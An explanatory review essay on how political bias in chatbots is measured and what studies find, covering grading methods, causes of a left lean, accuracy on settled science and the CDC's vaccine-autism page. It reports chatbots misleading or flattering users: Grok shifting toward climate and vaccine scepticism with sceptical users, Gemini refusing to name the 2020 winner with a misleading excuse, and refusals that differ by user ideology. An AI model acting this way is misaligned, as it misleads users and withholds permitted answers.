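OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own questions, definition of bias and grader, and both can train their models to do well on the result. A better score may therefore reflect practice at the test more than general fairness. Stray and colleagues call the companies' methods opaque. That criticism fits OpenAI better, because it published only simplified grading instructions. Anthropic released its prompt pairs and full instructions, so outsiders could repeat the test and get worse results for some models.

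Independent grading need not require many resources. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, used a Claude model as its judge and tested no Anthropic models. The researchers also hid the countries' names in some answers to see whether the judge's scores changed. Two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Counting the views in an answer

Other researchers ask the public instead of a grading model. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable, an answer represents. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their views on some of 60 questions and voted on each other's statements. They used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer covers a viewpoint if people in that group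 give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them. The score for a question is the fraction of the viewpoints found that the answer covers.

On gun control, for example, participants' votes fell into six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, would give the same answer 0.66.

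Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average for covering different views. Even the best answers from all eight combined reached only 0.69. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted to participants in another study (a correlation of −0.41), although with seven models this could easily be chance. The idea behind the score is still sound, because a bland answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone. Stray and colleagues object that the score can only rise as an answer adds views, even if the answer becomes tedious or including one group puts another off.

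### Balanced approval

Their own measure takes those trade-offs into account. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that the two sides of an issue give to an answer y. Remove every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one side and no less from the other side. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

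y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Suppose that a chatbot could give three answers about gun control:

| Answer | Approval, side A | Approval, side B | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for side A | 80% | 40% | 40 | Yes |
| Explains both sides well | 65% | 63% | 2 | Yes |
| Vague | 50% | 50% | 0 | No |

The vague answer has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the second answer, so the vague one is eliminated. The one-sided answer stays on the frontier because no other answer pleases side A as much, but its gap is 40 points, so the 65/63 answer wins.

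The rule has some odd consequences. Under the rule, an answer at 70/70 beats one at 95/69, even though it has 25 points less approval on one side and only one point more on the other. The winner also depends on which other answers are included. Without the 65/63 answer, the vague one would be on the frontier and would win.

Stray and colleagues adapted 200 questions, ranging from neutral to hostile, from Reddit posts on their 20 issues. Five models answered each question in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 American participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of issues on which each kind of answer was the neutral one.

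| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

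Liberals liked the ordinary answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. Grok's answers had almost no lean on average, but some other answer did better than Grok's on 19 of the 20 issues. The lean also varied by subject, and conservatives liked most models' answers on school vouchers and hate speech more than liberals did.

Liberals and conservatives both approved of the balanced answer about 8% less than an answer that took their own side, and rated it at most 2% less fair. The exceptions were a 26% drop among conservatives on abortion and a 14% drop among liberals on cutting police budgets. One participant rejected the balanced answer on vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". The balanced answers show what a model can do when told to be balanced, but GPT-5.4's ordinary answers were much less even.

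### Does approval track truth?

The researchers acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, even on value-driven issues. They hope that their method will still favour accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They have not tested this, and it could fail. Suppose that "Joe Biden won in 2020, and there was no fraud large enough to change the result" gets 90% approval from Democrats and 35% from Republicans, while "Both sides raise serious concerns about the result" gets 60% and 55%. Both answers would be on the frontier, and the formula would pick the second, which is misleading.

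This problem also affects value-driven issues. One of the 20 issues was a $15 federal minimum wage, and few participants could have told whether an answer's claims about job losses were right. Approval also can't explain why a model leans to one side. GPT-5.4's 12-point gap might come from slanted answers or from accurate statements that conservatives dislike.

A sensible fix is to check the facts first, then use public approval to choose among the accurate answers. Those answers would differ in emphasis and tone, and public opinion can be a good guide to which is better on those points.

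### What each method can show

A claim that a model is "neutral" means little unless it names the test, because different methods can give quite different impressions of closely related models. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on even-handedness and 38% on framing, and GPT-5.4 had the largest liberal lean in approval.

| Method | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice test | The direction of a model's lean, if researchers vary the wording and layout | An exact position, or how the model answers ordinary requests |
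| Paired prompts | Unequal help or effort for opposing requests | Whether either answer is true, or whether the two deserve equal treatment |
| Framing comparison | Double standards in tone and caveats | Whether a difference in tone reflects a real difference between the subjects |
| OpenAI's five axes | What form bias takes, and which questions bring it out | How the company's models compare with others, or bias that its grader shares |
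| Overton score | Which viewpoints an answer leaves out | Whether those views are well founded, or whether the answer is too long |
| Balanced approval | Which of the tested answers both sides accept | Whether that answer is accurate, or whether an untested one would do better |

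## Which way do models lean, and why?

Most tests place most chatbots to the left of the American political centre. Google's Gemini is usually the most balanced and Elon Musk's Grok the most conservative, though even Grok often gives left-leaning answers. The results vary by country and task, and researchers disagree about what causes the lean.

### American tests

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked people to compare anonymous answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, OpenAI's most and Gemini least. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School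 of Business, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers.

In one example from Stanford Graduate School of Business, a model wrote that ending the death penalty promotes fairness and shows that life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted and better. Ratings of slant can't show whether an answer is accurate. But Democrats also saw the slant, though they had little partisan reason to complain, which suggests that the perception didn't come only from Republicans' partisanship.

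*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 Washington Post test that used questions from this research. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter noted whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Its answers supported electing the president by popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and providing government health insurance for everyone. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided.

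The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time and only left-leaning arguments the other 7%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

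Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context. This is fair, because 30 words leave little space for a second view, although Gemini usually included one. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Chance is unlikely to explain those answers, because the Post asked each question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable. The scoring also ignored how good an argument was. It counted Gemini's answer as balanced for including a case for using the American military to conquer territory for resources, which no other model offered.

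### The Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and Instagram captions. They used neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each prompt, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated each text from +2 (entirely for the proposal) to −2 (entirely against).

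With neutral prompts, the GPT model behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large resembled one another, while Grok 4.3 differed from them on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.2 and the other models almost exactly 0. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. For Grok, the centre-right Moderates and the Social Democrats were almost equally close.

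Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its figures support. The study scored each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would depend on how strongly the party felt, regardless of which side it took. The measured distances all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, which could reflect cautious writing as much as centrist politics.

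The models also tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Grok's score of −0.46 on a third legal gender is stronger evidence of a political lean than its support for tougher laws on crime, because it goes against this tendency. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not yet finished checking the classifier against human judgement.

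### Earlier findings

Before 2025, most studies found that chatbots leaned left. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with American survey respondents and found that post-training moved the models leftwards. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) traced differences in lean to training text. In a study noted by Brookings in 2023, Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT with German and Dutch voting guides and described it as environmentalist and left-libertarian. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most tests placed most of them left of centre. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) found a dozen studies that reported a left lean and none that disagreed. In its own test of seven models,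 however, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable lean.

### Why the results conflict

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Washington Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish test by Bruinsma and colleagues. This is probably partly because the Post asked for very short answers to political questions, while Bruinsma and colleagues asked for essays, memos and posts, which gave the model far more room. OpenAI also updates the model behind ChatGPT often, so tests a few weeks apart may not be of the same version.

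The country matters as well. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an American study with a similar design in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Swedish politics accepts higher taxes and a larger welfare state, so the same answer can be moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. But the country can't explain all the differences between studies. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in neighbouring Denmark, run in February and March, that led researchers to conclude that chatbots are biased and unfit to give political advice. The models had to take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes, which is quite different from writing a memo.

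The choice of comparison group can reverse the order of the models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when compared with Congress but among the most liberal when compared with voters, to the left of the average strong Democrat. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE shifted in the opposite direction. The questions also differed, since the models voted on bills for the comparison with Congress and answered a public survey for the comparison with voters.

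Averages can also hide strong positions on individual issues. In the voter survey, Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Finally, models adjust their answers to the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models, tested on ten topics in three countries, changed their stances depending on the terms in a question, its political premises and the user's stated ideology. A single score for a model's lean is therefore an average, and the answers a particular user gets may lean differently.

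### Training text and post-training

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the public training data of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took large samples and had two other models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training leaned either way, but among those there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy areas, the stances in the text closely matched the three models' stances, with an average correlation of 0.88.

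This doesn't show that the text caused the lean, because the collections were so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that a model would probably match text it had never seen almost as well. Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained small models further on partisan news and social media posts, and the models' politics moved towards those of the text.

Another approach is to compare base models, which have learned only from raw text, with their post-trained versions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* does this for Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On an American survey, the base models were mostly near the centre, and all three post-trained versions were close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2022 questions, the difference between base and post-trained versions ranged from 1.0 points for Llama to 3.4 for Qwen, on a scale where strong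 Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart. The paper concludes that post-training creates the lean or greatly strengthens it.

Ceron and colleagues found instead that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished model. The two results may be compatible. Base models often ramble or ignore the question, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that this noise can make a real lean look smaller. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the three base models mostly gave the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative, whereas the post-trained versions were about as consistent as committed partisans. Training on raw text probably teaches a model to write both kinds of answer, with some tilt to the left, and post-training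 makes it favor one more consistently.

The example answers used in post-training could have this effect. In OLMo 3's first set of examples, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, a much larger imbalance than in the raw text.

### Raters, reward models and rules

Human raters are an obvious possible cause of a model's political lean, but there is little direct evidence about them. They may favour answers that match their own views or, as *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests, the views they think their employer wants. A developer could test this by having liberal and conservative raters score the same answers, training one model on each set of scores, and comparing the models.

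Changing the raters might not be enough, because a reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found similar differences, which were hard to remove. This is evidence that values can carry over from the base model, but neither word belongs to a political party, so it doesn't show that party lean carries over too.

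Developers' rules are another possible cause. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goal of making chatbots helpful, honest and harmless rests on assumptions that agree with left-leaning principles. This could account for a lean on gay rights, since a model that learns to avoid demeaning minorities will be less likely to endorse some conservative positions. It explains less well why OpenAI's model favored higher taxes on the wealthy.

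System prompts can change the lean, as Westwood and colleagues showed by instructing models to be neutral. But they are unlikely to have caused the lean in the Post's test or the Swedish one, because both tests used an API, without the instructions that companies add to their apps.

### Reward models trained on facts

If the lean came only from people's preferences, a reward model that learned only to prefer true statements should not have it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia on four collections of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, school science questions, claims about Wikipedia entries, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They first removed the political material they found, which was about 2% of TruthfulQA and less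 than 1% of the rest.

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

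The result doesn't show that left-leaning views are truer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like facts. Fulay and colleagues checked for stylistic clues with a simple model that used only short runs of words. Style could explain the lean in the collection of facts written by language models, but not in the other three collections. Work by Christian and colleagues suggests another possibility, that the base models already favoured left-leaning statements and the training only brought this out.

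A useful control would be to train the same models on the same statements with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If the models still leaned left, the truth of the statements would not be the cause. The question remains open, and Ceron and colleagues list the link between political stance and factual accuracy as a subject for future research.

### Does the lean only reflect the facts?

Some people defend the lean as plain accuracy. A model that accepts climate science and the result of the 2020 election will contradict more Republicans than Democrats, and calling this bias would be unfair. But if accuracy explains the whole lean, a model should also accept facts that liberals tend to resist, and it should have no lean on questions of value. A test could use items like these:

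| Statement | Americans more likely to resist it | A model that follows only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Human emissions are the main cause of recent warming | Conservatives | Agrees |
| Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal | Liberals | Agrees |
| Strict rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing | Liberals | Agrees |
| The United States should abolish the electoral college | Conservatives | Takes no side |

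None of the studies above makes this comparison directly, but their results count against the strong version of the claim. Westwood and colleagues mostly asked about trade-offs that facts can't settle, such as whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone, and respondents from both parties still saw a slant. Gemini presented both sides on such questions, and nothing suggests that it is less accurate about vaccines or the climate than other models.

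Fulay and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the claim that truth drives the lean. If it did, the lean should be especially strong on climate change, where the evidence is one-sided. But in the reward models trained on facts, the lean was much stronger on labour unions than on climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

The best evidence that accuracy explains the left lean is that larger models, which know more, seem to lean further left. Fulay and colleagues found this, as did *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with German parties. But larger models are also better at picking up the slant of their training text and raters' preferences, so the effect of size doesn't favour one explanation over another. Accuracy probably explains some of the disagreement between chatbots and conservatives on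 settled facts, but not why so many models take the liberal side on questions of value.

### Does it reflect the makers' politics?

If models inherited their makers' politics, companies with different politics should produce models that lean differently, especially on subjects their leaders care about. Grok partly fits this prediction. The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, in line with Musk's public stance. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, sees Musk's values in Grok's texts and recalls him saying he wanted the model closer to his own views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that Grok models were the most conservative on average.

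Other models fit much less well. Gab wanted a conservative chatbot, but its model, Arya, mostly made left-leaning arguments. China executes more people than any other country, but the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, argued against the death penalty. Even Grok gave the Post more wholly left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Rozado showed that a modest amount of politically slanted training data can move a model to a chosen part of the spectrum, so a company that wanted a particular lean could probably get it. So many models from companies with such different owners lean left that this looks more like a common default than a series of separate decisions.

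Neuman and colleagues go further and deny that programmers' preferences are the cause. They attribute the lean to training on democratic, rights-focused writing. Part of their evidence comes from asking models to explain their own answers, a method they admit is unreliable. They also list human feedback and safety training among the causes, and developers control both. A company can therefore be responsible for a lean that nobody there intended, particularly if it measures the lean and leaves it in place. Outsiders could judge intent better if companies published the instructions they give raters and measured each model's lean before and after every stage of training.

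## Do models give a straight answer when the evidence is clear?

A model that leans left on taxes can still be accurate about climate change. Settled questions have known answers, so accuracy on them is easier to measure than political lean. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most leading models usually gave the right answer when asked plainly. Grok did worse than the others, and some models became less accurate or less willing to answer after the user expressed doubts.

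### Climate change and vaccines

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six models in mid-2026, plus a smaller set about vaccines. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. GPT-5.5 and Claude graded the answers from 0 to 10. On climate change, a 10 meant that the answer matched the scientific consensus that humans are causing the warming and that it is serious.

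When users gave no hint of their own views, every model averaged at least 9.6 on climate change. On vaccine safety, which GPT-5.5 graded alone, four models averaged 9.6 or more, while Claude averaged 8.4 and Grok 7.0. Claude's 8.4 covers only its first replies to a question without context. Claude scored at least 9.87 with every group of users who had stated a view, including sceptics, so the lower score probably reflects cautious first replies more than doubt about vaccines.

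Elon Musk's company xAI presents Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. An earlier version, Grok 3, did worse on climate. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* (2025), the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes asking it whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes, but Grok cited findings from American government scientists and then set them against the arguments of people who play down the danger. It told a reporter that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water".

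Dessler's question isn't an ideal test, because "urgent" is partly a judgement. Many scientists would also agree with Grok's remark that the planet will survive but people and vulnerable species are at risk. The stronger evidence in the article comes from Théo Alves Da Costa, who leads the French non-profit Data for Good. He found that about 10% of the time Grok made misleading claims, such as that solar cycles are causing the warming, and that no other major model did so.

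In 2024, users got Gab's chatbot Arya to reveal its system prompt, which told it to believe that climate change was a scam, that vaccines were bad and that the 2020 election was rigged. A model with such instructions can give false answers even if it learned the right ones in training.

### Evolution and the 2020 election

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers evolution, climate change and vaccine safety. The researchers collected 135,000 answers from open versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral while varying how sceptical the user sounded. On climate change, scepticism made Llama assert the consensus about three times as strongly and Qwen somewhat more strongly, while Mistral hardly changed. Pushing back against a sceptic is better than giving in, but a model that states the consensus more firmly to sceptics gives everyone else a vaguer answer. The versions tested were small and old by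 2026 standards, so the result is a poor guide to the leading chatbots.

If a user asks whether evolution is "just a theory", the answer "Yes, evolution is a theory" is correct in the scientific sense but can mislead, because the user probably means a guess. A straight answer explains the difference and adds that fossils and DNA both show that humans share ancestors with other animals. It doesn't need to address whether God guided evolution, because biology doesn't settle that.

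The main problem with questions about the 2020 US presidential election was that some chatbots refused to answer them. In early 2024 Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections worldwide, and Microsoft's Copilot also refused such questions. In June 2024 Wired reported that neither chatbot would identify the winner of the 2020 election, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama correctly named Joe Biden. Gemini was still declining many questions about elections and politicians in early 2025.

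Chatbots made mistakes about voting rules, and someone given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote, so it was sensible for the companies to send voters to their local election office. But that reason for caution didn't apply to a result that had been certified more than three years earlier. Gemini's standard reply at the time, "I'm still learning how to answer this question", was also misleading, because it suggested that the model couldn't answer the question when Google had chosen to block it.

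*Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested seven chatbots from 2024 on nine conspiracy theories and found a similar contrast. Gemini 1.5 Flash often avoided answering, especially on political topics. Grok usually answered, and often pointed to facts and reliable sources, but it also gave the theories some credence by presenting both sides.

### How a true answer can mislead

An answer with no false sentences is still misleading if an ordinary reader would draw a false conclusion from it and the model had the information to prevent this.

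| Kind of answer | Example | When it misleads | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss elections", when asked who won in 2020 | The reader concludes that the result is in doubt, or the stated reason is false | The question is about values, or the model lacks the facts |
| Changing the subject | "Joe Biden took office in January 2021", when asked whether he won fairly | It sounds like an answer but avoids the claim of fraud | The question rests on a false premise that needs correcting first |
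| "It's complex" | "Autism has many causes, and scientists don't fully understand them", when asked about vaccines | The uncertainty concerns other causes | The uncertainty concerns what the user asked |
| Equal space | One paragraph for climate scientists and one for those who deny human influence | The reader takes equal space for equal support | The user asked what each side believes |

The third row is the hardest to judge, because almost every settled question has related questions that are unsettled. Scientists are confident that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the IPCC's likely range for the eventual warming from doubling its concentration is 2.5 to 4°C. A model can accurately give this range, but it is misleading if it uses the range to suggest that the cause of the warming is uncertain. Under Goldfarb and colleagues' standards for news answers, an appeal to nuance passes only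 if the answer then describes something that really is complicated.

Some developers count such vagueness as a harm. The documentation for *Apertus* (2025), an open model from Switzerland, lists risks to avoid, including medical hoaxes and failing to correct the impression that scientists are divided on climate change.

A hedge is also dishonest if it misrepresents what the model would otherwise conclude. Suppose a model writes "scientists continue to debate the causes of global warming". If it gives human causation a 60% chance when asked for a probability in a separate conversation, it is mistaken but consistent. If it says 99%, the hedge misrepresents the model's assessment, and the developer should look for the cause in post-training or the system prompt. This check is easy to run, but it only works if the model states its probabilities candidly.

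### How often models refuse, and whom

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Phan and colleagues asked models to help with political tasks, such as arguing for one side, and counted a refusal when the model declined. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. When the user had asked for one side only, between 27% (DeepSeek) and 42% (Claude) of answers included caveats or counterarguments.

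Timoneda instead asked models for their own view and counted any answer that didn't take a position as a refusal, even a long and informative account of both sides. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time on abortion, Grok 4.3 85%, and GPT-5.5 7%. A low refusal rate is good in Phan and colleagues' test, where the user wants help with a task, but a high rate on abortion may just mean that the model doesn't give opinions on a question of value, which is reasonable.

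A model is harder to defend if it withholds its opinions more often from users on one side than from users on the other. In Timoneda's study, users revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the share of answers that took a position.

| Model | Strongly liberal user | Strongly conservative user |
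|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% |

Refusals therefore don't consistently favour one party. Claude answered strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals, while GPT-5.5, Mistral and DeepSeek answered liberals more often. Grok was less one-sided than the table suggests, because it answered moderate conservatives more often than any other group. Gemma never answered any group. Users can't detect these differences from a single conversation, and a test that scores every refusal as a centrist answer hides them.

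### Giving way to the user

On settled questions, the concern is that a model will change its account of the facts to suit the user. Timoneda repeated the experiment with users who doubted or accepted climate science:

| Model | No stated view | Strong sceptic | Strongly accepts the science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
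| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

Four of the models gave everyone essentially the same answer. They were able to adapt, since all six changed their stated opinion of pineapple on pizza to suit the user. Gemma's score looks nearly as good, but it leaves out refusals. Gemma took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, the users most likely to be wrong about the climate, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else.

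Grok always answered, but its answers changed. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause the warming but played down how serious it is. Roughly a quarter agreed with the sceptic that the warming is mostly natural. On vaccine safety, Grok averaged 5.2 with strong sceptics and 3.7 with moderate ones. Flattery can't fully explain the changes, because Grok's climate score also fell, from 9.6 to 8.4, with users who accepted the science. A long conversation about the dispute may have led Grok to treat the question as more open.

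A model can also infer a user's views on one subject from their views on another. Global Witness, a campaign group, tested this during the UN climate talks in November 2025 and reported the results in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). One invented user disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and trusted online influencers, but said nothing about the climate. When this user asked whom to trust on climate change, Grok recommended known deniers as "climate truth-tellers". It also cited a UN forecast of food shortages under net zero that Global Witness could not find. ChatGPT named some sceptics too, but warned that scientists disputed many of their claims. Meta AI gave this user much the same list as it gave one who trusted scientists.

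Global Witness asked each chatbot seven questions and reported examples without rates, so its test shows what chatbots can say but not how often they say it. ChatGPT's approach also seems defensible, since the user had asked for people they could trust and ChatGPT included a warning with the names.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, many containing a claim that needed correction or qualification, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They counted implied agreement, such as hedging where the model should have disagreed. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, so a model can become too agreeable even without an accurate picture of the person. Labels and opinions may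 also each have an effect. According to Timoneda, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that they shift a model's answers separately.

Developers often blame models' habit of agreeing with users on human raters who reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this explanation in three collections of human ratings. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the more agreeable answer won 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20%, with the rest ties. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap grew from 9 points to 23. In a collection designed to represent people from five countries, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. Who the raters are and what developers ask them to do therefore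 matter a good deal.

Pressing a model for a direct answer can improve what it says. When Timoneda's users did this without saying which answer they wanted, all six models moved towards the consensus on climate change. Grok gained 0.85 points with each press and Gemma 0.52. Some of the first answers were evidently vaguer than they needed to be, and a user who doesn't press gets only those. Arguing with a model, however, can make it give way. Timoneda cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models gave way two to three times as much over several rounds of argument as when asked a direct question.

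### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

So far the right answer has been the one that official bodies give. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) long told readers that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, but on 19 November 2025 it changed its web page. The CDC now wrote that the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism (quoted in Patient Care, 2025). It also suggested that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

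The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism*", remained on the page. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a footnote attributed this to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee. A chatbot searching the web could therefore have quoted the page in support of either answer.

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, said he had personally ordered the change to the CDC's website, KFF Health News reported. No new discovery had prompted it. CDC officials said political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The American Academy of Pediatrics accused the CDC of promoting false information and pointed to more than 40 studies from seven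 countries, covering over 5.6 million people. Several doctors told CIDRAP News that they could no longer trust the agency (*After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*).

The new wording relies on a standard that no evidence could meet, because no study can rule out every possible effect, however small. In 2019 Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom had an autism diagnosis. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The study doesn't strictly rule out a 2% increase, but 2% of a 1% risk is one extra case in about 5,000 children, and nothing in the data suggests that even this small effect exists.

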